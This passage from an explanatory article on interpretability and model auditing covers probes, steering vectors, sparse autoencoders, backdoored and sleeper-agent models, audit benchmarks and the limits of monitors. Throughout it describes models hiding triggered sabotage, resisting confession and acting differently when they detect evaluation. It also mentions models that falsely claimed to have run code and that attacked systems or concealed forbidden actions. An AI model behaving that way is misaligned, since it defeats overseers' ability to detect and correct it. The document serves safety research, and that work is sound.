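| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes predict parts of speech equally well, but the linear probe's score is much better evidence about ELMo. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is unlike real language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same random tag. Researchers still use control tasks, often adapting them to test for a particular shortcut. For example, the probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) might have succeeded by detecting only how far a model had got through its written reasoning. When the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, the AUROC fell by an average of 0.28 in one model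 and 0.26 in another, so the probes had learned more than position.

High selectivity doesn't show that the model uses the information. In the random layers that Hänni and colleagues studied, for example, a probe can read features that nothing uses. To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers usually have to change the activations and see what happens.

### One vector for four tasks

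Steering is a common technique that adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs. People who interpret the results often rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that the high-level features a network uses correspond to directions in its activation space. In a common version, adding two vectors combines their features, and lengthening a vector makes its feature stronger.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives counterexamples to both parts of this version in ordinary language models. Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄, such that scaling v by each strength and adding it steers the model towards a different task. One of the tasks was to write responses with a negative sentiment. If length only controlled intensity, the four strengths would produce more or less of the same behaviour. Hewitt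 also found two vectors that each steer the model towards a different task, but whose sum steers it towards an unrelated third task.

It isn't hard to see how a network could do this. If t is the strength of the vector, three ReLU neurons can compute

ReLU(t − 1) − 2 ReLU(t − 2) + ReLU(t − 3)

This is 1 when t is 2, and zero when t is below 1 or above 3. Other neurons with different thresholds could respond only when t is near 5 or 8, so the same direction could trigger a different behaviour at each strength. (This only illustrates the possibility, since Hewitt's models may work differently.)

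Hewitt sees no reason to consider vectors found by gradient descent less natural than vectors from SAEs or from differences between average activations. Gradient descent can find strange inputs that would never come up in normal use, and perhaps it has done so here. But averages in a space with thousands of dimensions are odd too, and vectors found by gradient descent steer models better. Hewitt challenges anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

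Steering a model with a direction may not show what that direction means. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts into sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, and the feature for the right concept was among the top twenty at most 0.4% of the time. The SAE may be partly responsible for this low rate.

This answer is weaker when the goal is to read a model. A probe adds nothing to the activations, so all that matters is how they vary on the model's actual inputs. Even if a vector steers the model well, it may never occur at the strengths used for steering unless someone adds it. Researchers could check this by measuring how far the activations move along Hewitt's vector on ordinary text.

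Even if the activations vary in this way, a probe could still read them. In the ReLU example, a probe along v recovers t exactly, although the later neurons respond to t very nonlinearly. The risk is in interpreting the reading, because a probe with its threshold at 1 would classify strengths of 2 and 5 as the same concept even though they lead to different behaviours. Hewitt accepts that linear probes work well and that some directions may be linear, but argues that safety work shouldn't depend on this being true in general.

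### Checking for a concept and discovering one

Probes are good at checking for concepts people already have in mind. Google could build a monitor for cyberattack requests because experts knew what such requests look like and could label thousands of them. Probes can't be trained this way for a concept nobody has thought of, because nobody can label examples of it.

Smith and colleagues note that people expect unsupervised methods such as SAEs to be useful for safety because these methods make it easier to discover features that nobody anticipated. In their own project, though, the SAE was mainly useful for discovering problems with the data. An auditor could train a probe for each of a thousand possible dangers with little compute, but the probes would cover only dangers that someone had imagined and could illustrate with examples.

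A reliable lie detector would partly get around this. Models with very different hidden goals might all have to lie when asked about them, so a probe for one known concept could expose many unknown ones. That makes it a serious problem that deception probes transfer badly. Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors may be useful as one tool among several, but are nowhere near supporting a confident claim that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal.

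An auditor with a perfect lie detector would still have to ask the right questions. Cooney and colleagues also think that developers could probably train a model that has a harmful goal but isn't aware enough of it to report it. If the auditor asked such a model about the goal, it would honestly deny having it, and the detector would correctly find no lie.

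## Rare and context-dependent dispositions

Ordinary testing tends to reveal whatever a model does often, so auditors worry most about behaviour that needs unusual circumstances. A model might, for example, write sound code for everyone except one company. Superposition seems to make such dispositions especially hard to detect:

1. A disposition that shows only in unusual circumstances is a sparse feature.
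2. Sparse features are the cheapest to store in superposition.
3. Features in superposition are the hardest to find.
4. So the dispositions that matter most for safety may be the least visible.

Suppose the circumstances that trigger a disposition come up once in 100 million tokens. A sample of a billion tokens then contains about ten cases. A sample of ten million, the size that Templeton and colleagues used to check which dictionary entries were dead, has only about a 10% chance of containing one. But if a company's model processes a trillion tokens a day, the circumstances will come up about 10,000 times daily.

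The argument is partly right, but it blames superposition for a difficulty that comes mostly from rarity itself.

### Frequency and dictionary size

The best evidence that rare concepts are harder to find comes from the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model short prompts that named a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and looked up the five most active dictionary entries on the last token. Claude described what each entry responded to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. The model could list all the London boroughs, but even the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of them.

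In tests on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept's chance of having a dictionary entry depended closely on how often its name appeared in text like the SAE's training data. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept whose frequency was above a threshold slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of live entries. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live entries, so its threshold was a little under one mention per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need roughly 100 million live entries to be likely to include a concept mentioned once per 100 million tokens. If 65% of its entries were dead, as in the largest dictionary, it would need nearly 300 million entries in total.

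The compute needed to train an SAE grows faster than the SAE's size. If an SAE needs a certain number of examples of each feature to learn it, learning ten times as many features takes ten times as much data. Compute depends on the number of features multiplied by the amount of data, so it increases about a hundredfold.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah compared such features to dark matter. Claude had information about small coffee shops in San Francisco, but the dictionary had features for only some of the city's neighbourhoods. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred shops, streets and parks, so Olah inferred that the model had at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary. The rarest might be effectively impossible to find without a much more efficient method.

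However, a dictionary can capture information that has no entry of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A small dictionary may also lack more than rare features. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstruct the same texts badly. If only rare features were missing, you would expect a larger dictionary to reconstruct many of those texts much better, leaving different ones as the worst.

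### A rare combination of common features

A rare disposition may not need a rare feature of its own. Imagine a model that sabotages code when three conditions hold at once: the code is for a bank, it handles payments, and nobody will review it. If each condition holds for one token in 500, independently of the others, all three hold for one token in 125 million. Let a, b and c be 1 when the conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Then a single neuron can detect the combination by computing

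ReLU(a + b + c − 2)

which is 1 when all three hold and 0 in every other case. A billion-token sample has about two million examples of each condition but only eight of the combination. An SAE could easily find features for all three conditions and still have no entry for the combination that matters.

The auditor would then have the right features without knowing which of them the model combines. With 10,000 common features, there are about 170 billion possible sets of three. The auditor could find the combination by reading the neuron's weights, but only if they had some reason to examine that neuron, which might also serve more ordinary functions.

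A neuron's label can be correct but incomplete, as with the Colorado neuron that Tigges and colleagues studied, which has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They found that neurons had most of their influence at extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Over a billion tokens, that is about 60 million extreme activations per neuron. If ten of those come from a rare trigger, an auditor who reads a random thousand has about a one in 6,000 chance of seeing any of them. Sorting the activations by strength would help if the trigger produced some of the strongest ones. Shone and Dunlap's 1% figure for neurons adding two unrelated concepts at once also covers only the cases they sampled, which probably would not include anything this rare.

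A general aim should be much easier to notice. A model looking for chances to gain power would have to assess many ordinary situations to find a good one, so features related to the aim would often be active even if the model rarely acted on it.

Some evidence for this comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, starts to behave badly in unrelated ways. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* trained SAEs on the original models, then compared each model's average activations on the same prompts before and after the harmful training. The features that became stronger included some for villainous characters and gaslighting. The SAEs trained on the original models could already represent these features, and the features were active often enough to show up in an average.

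But a disposition doesn't require a persistent goal. A model might have no harmful plan until it encounters a situation in which one follows naturally from other things it has learned.

### Cheap to store, but seldom worth learning

Superposition does cause less error when features are rare. In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, if each feature is on with probability 10⁻⁸, the expected error from overlapping directions is about 67 million times smaller than the error from dropping a feature. But dropping the feature adds an expected error of only about 10⁻⁸, so training puts very little pressure on the model to represent it at all. In the toy model of Guo and colleagues, a rare feature was the most likely to get no direction when dimensions were limited.

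Large models learn many rare things. A training run of 15 trillion tokens would include 150,000 cases of something that comes up once in 100 million tokens, and knowing about a coffee shop helps a model predict the texts that mention it. But a disposition to sabotage code in rare circumstances lowers the loss only if the training data or the rewards favour sabotage in those circumstances. If the circumstances never came up in training, the sabotage would have to be a by-product of features that were useful elsewhere, and those features are probably fairly common.

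Deliberate poisoning is an exception. An attacker can put many examples of a trigger into the training data even though the trigger will almost never occur in use. The model then gets a strong training signal for an input that an auditor's sample is unlikely to contain.

### When the data never contains the trigger

In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, the best SAE handled overlapping directions well but uneven frequencies much less well. A disposition is even harder to detect if its trigger never occurs in the auditor's data, because its features may never be active. In that case, no method of decomposing activations can find them, even if the network gives each feature its own neuron.

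Superposition removes one clue to a hidden trigger, which is an unusually inactive neuron. A neuron that only detected the trigger would be inactive on all the auditor's texts, and this might lead someone to examine its weights. When the trigger's detector shares neurons with common features, no part of the network stands out as inactive.

The frequency of a trigger also depends on which texts the auditor uses. testingthewaters suggests testing interpretability methods on gibberish, strange tokens known to make models malfunction, jailbreaks, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and random patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. These are rare on the internet, but an auditor can produce any number of them, or of any other trigger they suspect. Triggers that nobody has thought of remain a problem.

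Probes have the same limitation. In "Simple probes can catch sleeper agents" (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models with hidden triggers that researchers had installed. They built their probes from general questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and didn't need examples of the trigger. The probes could detect when a model was about to misbehave, which makes them useful as an alarm, but only once the trigger appears.

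In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters by steering them along a direction built from six of these questions. This worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger.

### Audits with a known answer

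To measure how well an audit works, researchers usually install a behaviour in a model and ask someone else to find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective, and three of them found it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made this kind of test repeatable by using an AI agent as the auditor. They installed each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B with four combinations of training methods, producing 56 models, which they also trained not to confess. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

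The agent reliably found flattery just by talking to the model, since a model that flatters everyone does so in nearly every conversation. It had much more trouble with a model that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that read activations helped, but a tool that made the model write the user's side of many different conversations did. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

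The model had in effect revealed its trigger, because its training had included so many users of that kind. An attacker who poisoned the training data might leave the same clue, but a disposition that arose as a by-product of ordinary training might not be detectable in this way.

An SAE helped with another context-dependent behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation when the conversation turned to specific legislation. On one version of this model, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The SAE had found features related to AI governance and regulation in the model's activations on 50 generic prompts, so some trace of the behaviour was visible without a prompt designed to trigger it. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the rarity argument. But other tools did better, including two that worked only by prompting the model and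 each led to success in 15 of 16 runs.

The agent's success depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The easiest group had learned from documents describing their behaviour. The hardest group had learned from example conversations and had then gone through a more effective kind of training against confessing. On that group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so the rarity of a behaviour can't explain the gap.

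### Finding a disposition without its trigger

Some newer methods don't need the trigger to occur. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant, trigger-free examples of an unwanted behaviour and measure how readily it learns the behaviour. They expect a model that already shows the behaviour in some circumstances to need less training to show it everywhere.

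The training changes only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters. Training too few teaches the model nothing, while training all of them can teach the behaviour to almost any model, so neither reveals a difference. If e(p) is a score for how strongly the model shows the behaviour afterwards, the measure is

R = e(p) / e(1)

An R near 1 means that the limited training worked almost as well as full training.

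The first test used five small models that each misbehaved only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answers. One of them, for example, then stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten standard techniques for eliciting hidden behaviour could not distinguish these models from harmless controls, but training 5% of the parameters on 450 examples distinguished all five. Even without controls, the method identified the right behaviour for four of the five.

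The method also worked on behaviour that nobody had installed. One test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model in the neuron study by Tigges and colleagues. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made this model claim to have run code it had not run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With p at 5%, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. In another test, Kane and colleagues distinguished Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, from two models that don't.

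A model could also learn a behaviour slowly for reasons unrelated to hidden dispositions. All five of the small models struggled to learn laziness, including the one that already had it. Anger and drug recommendations may be hard to teach because the developer trained the model to avoid them. Kane and colleagues don't know how often their method raises false alarms or misses a behaviour. The method doesn't reveal what triggers a behaviour, and it needs examples of the unwanted behaviour, although examples of related behaviour were enough on seven AuditBench models chosen because they showed their behaviours clearly.

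So the auditor no longer has to guess when a model will misbehave, only roughly what it will do. That is probably easier, since people can list many kinds of harm but not every situation that might cause one.

An auditor who has an earlier version of the model may not need examples either, because a change in the weights is present however rarely the trigger occurs. In their second article, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They studied models with installed backdoors, models with emergent misalignment, and models that had picked up a trait from another model's outputs that seemed unrelated to it. They looked for the neurons behind each trained behaviour and used them to build auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights.

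They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had already acquired in pretraining, the initial training on a huge collection of text. This fits the idea that a new disposition is mostly a new arrangement of existing parts. It should help an auditor, because labels from the original model would still be informative. But comparing the two versions can only reveal what changed. It would miss a disposition that dates from pretraining, because both versions would have it. One bad change could also be hard to pick out among the many that a developer's main fine-tuning makes for good reasons.

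### Installed behaviours and natural ones

Most of these results come from behaviours that researchers deliberately installed through short training runs with a single aim. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such training changes only a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. A disposition that emerged gradually over months of training on many tasks might be more diffuse and harder to find. An auditor's success in finding installed behaviours is therefore only weak evidence that they would find natural ones. Failure is more informative but not conclusive, because the models in AuditBench were also trained to resist confessing, and a model with a natural disposition might not have had that training.

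Unlearning is an intermediate case. Shone and Dunlap found that when unlearning generalizes beyond its training examples, it appears to do so through mechanisms that resemble backdoors. These methods were designed to remove knowledge, not to create a context-dependent response. If the finding is right, fine-tuning can produce something like a backdoor without anyone intending it, though the training still targeted one narrow subject.

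Gemma's distress and Qwen's false claims about code are better stand-ins for natural dispositions, but people had already found both by prompting the models. Researchers can only test an auditing method on behaviour they installed or somebody has already seen, so their tests leave out natural dispositions that no one has yet triggered.

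## Showing that a network contains no unwanted mechanism

An auditor needs only one example to prove that a network has a hidden behaviour, but a finding that it has none must hold for every input and every mechanism. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens.

Random testing gives some assurance. If a million randomly chosen prompts all get acceptable answers, you can be 95% confident that the failure rate on prompts of that kind is below about three in a million. But even that rate could mean many failures in a widely used model, and the estimate doesn't cover other kinds of prompts.

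A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with being evaluated from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%, so the perfect score had come from the model detecting the tests.

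Researchers who look inside a network must still rule out every possible unwanted mechanism. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), they still lack a general logic for inferring formal claims about mechanisms from the results of interpretability experiments.

### Clear labels are not enough

Proving absence can be hard even if every neuron has one obvious job. Take a network whose inputs are all 0 or 1, and a 3-SAT formula with clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". For that clause, add the neuron

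v = ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

which is 1 when the inputs violate the clause and 0 otherwise. With one such neuron for each clause, the output neuron computes

ReLU(1 − v₁ − v₂ − …)

which is 1 only if the inputs satisfy every clause. Suppose that an output of 1 means "sabotage the code". Then showing that the network never sabotages anything is the same task as showing that the formula has no solution.

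If the formula is random, with a million variables and ten million clauses, the network will almost certainly never sabotage anything. But the known efficient methods for proving this need around a thousand clauses per variable, and this formula has only ten, so the auditor could label every neuron correctly and still have no proof.

As with planted cliques, this doesn't show that trained networks are equally hard to check. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in 2024 that many questions about circuits in multi-layer perceptrons are intractable, and that even approximate answers are often intractable to compute. Some more modest questions have efficient algorithms. These hardness results are for the worst case, so they don't show that finding circuits in trained networks is equally hard.

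### Telling two mechanisms apart

An auditor who knows what a model will do may still need to know why. Christiano's 2022 question about distinguishing mechanisms comes from the case of a model that predicts what cameras will show. The model might predict smiling people because the people will be happy, or because someone will have tampered with the cameras. An AI system that chooses actions by their predicted results could therefore choose to tamper with the cameras.

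Interpretability wouldn't solve this problem if no efficient method could tell the two cases apart. ARC points out that you could "understand" the model in some other sense and still not know which reason applied. You would then need another safeguard, such as making it harder to tamper with the cameras than to do the job properly.

Christiano's example of Fermat's primality test also shows how a computation can contain the answer without anyone noticing. With a = 2, the number 561 passes because 2⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when you divide it by 561, just as it would if 561 were prime. One way to calculate this is to start with 2³⁵ and square it four times. The remainders are

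263, 166, 67, 1, 1

So 67² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. If n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1 are 1 and n − 1, so 561 can't be prime. This improvement, the Rabin–Miller test, uses only numbers that the Fermat calculation had already produced.

Mathematicians had no test like this until the 1970s. Long before then, they could have written out every intermediate value, as an auditor can record every activation, but they didn't know what to check.

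### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's hope that trained networks have explanations rests on an informal principle from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who suggests that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, you would expect an explanation. ARC proposed a precise version of the principle in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

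It concerns reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that takes in 3n bits and outputs 3n bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, called the verifier, that takes in C and a string of bits π, called the advice, such that:

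- for every C with property P, there is an advice string π, with length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such advice string exists.

ARC suggests generating a random circuit with n² layers. Each layer divides the 3n wires into random groups of three and applies a random reversible gate to each group.

A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. With n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in twenty zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random function, each would have roughly a one in a million chance of giving an output that does too, so you would expect about a million such cases. The probability of none would be about 10^(−455,000). There are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits of this size, so you wouldn't expect even one of them to have property P by luck.

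Some circuits do have this property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an ending of zeros into an ending of ones, and the advice could simply describe this. The conjecture implies that every circuit with the property has some feature that the verifier can identify using short advice.

If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. Most complexity theorists think that is false. With 99%, the verifier can accept a circuit just because it has a structure that might lead to property P. For example, if a circuit ignores its first n bits and scrambles the rest, it has about a 37% chance of having the property. The verifier has to accept the circuits of this kind that have the property, and it may accept the others too.

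The conjecture covers every circuit with the property, however the circuit came about, so it also applies to structure that nobody planted. If it is true, even an accidental product of training would have some checkable sign of why it has such a surprising property. If it is false, some circuits might have the property for no reason that anyone could efficiently check. ARC writes that in that case it might lose faith in the idea that neural networks are explainable.

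The conjecture wouldn't be enough for an auditor, because it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the advice efficiently. The verifier can also accept circuits that lack the property, so its acceptance wouldn't prove that the unwanted outputs never occur.

The conjecture is still open. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* points out that refuting it would prove NP ≠ coNP and therefore P ≠ NP, which is one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. ARC doesn't expect a proof either, because it suspects that the conjecture, if true, doesn't follow from the standard axioms.

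There is little evidence so far. In the discussion under ARC's post, its researchers report that the small circuits with property P they examined all had very obvious structure. They also say that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. ARC's 2026 overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, acknowledges that the organisation doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of how to identify such structure and use it.

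### Estimating how often something would happen

ARC now mainly aims to estimate how often a network would do something catastrophic, rather than to prove that it never would. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold for one input in 10¹⁸. You could estimate that rate from about three million runs of the model, whereas random testing would need around 10¹⁸ runs to produce a single catastrophic output.

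The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If one shared feature made all three hold at once, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The estimator therefore needs a reliable account of the network's structure. ARC doesn't require this account to be readable by people. It could be as long and incomprehensible as the network itself, provided an algorithm could use it.

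*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents the most developed result so far, an algorithm for networks with random weights. It estimates a network's average output from the weights, without running the network on any input. The algorithm treats the distribution of activations in each layer as roughly bell-shaped, then corrects for the most important deviations. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of random testing with less than a hundredth of the computation. It could also give useful estimates for some events a hundred times too rare for random testing to detect.

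Mechanistic estimation is much harder for a trained network than for a random one. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular, more complicated deviations important, so the algorithm would need advice about which ones to track. ARC hopes to build up this advice during training, partly because the finished weights might be too obfuscated to analyse.

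### Typical inputs and chosen ones

Superposition itself can make a network do things it doesn't usually do. Interference between features mostly cancels out on typical inputs, but it can add up on deliberately chosen ones, even when the features are very weak.

In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, where directions typically overlap by about 1/64, suppose that 1,000 features each have a strength of 0.05. If their effects on some other feature have random signs, the total interference is about

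0.05 × √1000 / 64 ≈ 0.02

If someone picks features whose effects all have the same sign, it is

0.05 × 1000 / 64 ≈ 0.78

A later neuron with a threshold of ½ would respond as if the other feature were present, even though that feature is absent and no active feature is strong.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a network give a wrong answer. They trained toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, then changed each input by up to 10% of the average input's size, in a direction meant to do the most damage. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, apart from a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Training the models on such attacks made them more robust and reduced superposition.

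Gorton and Lewis suggest that ordinary training reduces the average interference, while training on attacks reduces the worst interference. This would explain why a network can work very well on normal data and still have serious failures that anyone can find by looking for them.

The evidence from a real network is less direct. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of ResNet18, an image classifier, more accurately when it had been trained to resist larger attacks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, but robust training might also simplify the activations in other ways. They could not change the amount of superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changed.

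If they are right, an auditor could have a complete list of a network's features and mechanisms, find each of them harmless, and still miss a failure caused by many small overlaps adding up rather than by any single part. To guarantee that no such failure exists, the auditor would have to bound the total interference over all possible inputs, including those an attacker had searched for.

One proposal for getting such limits comes from physics. You can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking every molecule, because most details of the molecules' motion don't affect it. Physicists use techniques called renormalisation to remove fine details step by step and work out which ones still affect large-scale behaviour. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing the same for neural networks and bounding the influence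 of whatever an explanation leaves out.

If each step of simplification halved the effect of some detail, ten steps would shrink the effect to less than a thousandth of its original size, and you could safely ignore the detail. If each step instead increased the effect by 10%, it would be about 2.6 times as large after ten steps, and leaving the detail out would be a mistake. A rare trigger could easily be the second sort of detail, since a single neuron can change everything a model does next.

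Greenspan and colleagues present this as a research agenda and don't yet have any guarantees. In physics, distance or energy usually provides a natural scale, but nobody knows the equivalent in a language model. They warn that a badly chosen scale could produce cryptic descriptions.

### What the laboratories concluded

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team writes that nearly complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach, and that its useful results have come from very incomplete understanding.

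The team also thinks it had been measuring the wrong things. It spent much of 2024 improving the reconstruction error and sparsity of sparse autoencoders without knowing what a somewhat lower error would make possible. It now prefers to start with a task that has a measurable result, such as stopping a model from noticing that it is being tested. It hasn't ruled out that more ambitious goals are achievable with enough time and investment.

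Nanda, who leads the team, said in an interview that he didn't see a realistic way to understand models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want. In reply to the team's announcement, one critic argued that important discoveries are nearly impossible to justify in advance by their uses, so choosing projects for their expected usefulness could steer researchers away from such discoveries.

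Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year, which Lindsey attributes mainly to urgent needs. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, so monitors that read only the text can miss more. There have also been real incidents to investigate, in which models attacked other people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while turning its activations into text is proving tractable.

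*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such tool, the natural language autoencoder. The autoencoder uses two copies of the language model. One learns to describe an activation vector in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

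During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model appeared to believe it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The researchers checked these cases with other methods. AI agents with the tool also did better than the alternatives at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the two copies could in principle rely on wording that helps the reconstruction but misleads a human reader. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training, which is reassuring but doesn't rule this out. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the tool can invent thoughts the model never had, and that you can't trace a statement to a particular part of the activation.

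Anthropic's Jacobian lens measures how small changes in a layer's activations affect later parts of the model, and averages the results over many positions in text to find which words the layer's contents point towards. Some positions contribute mostly noise. In October 2026 Anthropic described an improved version that groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. This version more reliably picks up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

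Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. Like probes, they can detect an unwanted mechanism only once it becomes active, so they can't show in advance that a network contains none.

### Hardness or priorities

Both laboratories' reasons concern how soon work on explaining a network completely would produce useful results, and what else the same people could do. These are good reasons for changing priorities, but they don't show whether an efficient method exists. Neither laboratory argues that the task is computationally hard in the complexity theorist's sense.

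The decisions are still some evidence that the problem is difficult. Both teams had full access to large models, plenty of computing power and several years. If a complete explanation had been close, they would probably have kept going. But this is evidence about the methods they tried, many of which relied on sparse autoencoders. Cammarata thinks the outlook is much better for researchers who study a network's neurons directly, with AI agents running experiments at a scale that people couldn't manage.

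Two teams that need results within 18 months might make the same choice, even if one expects to explain a frontier model completely in ten years and the other thinks a complete explanation is impossible.
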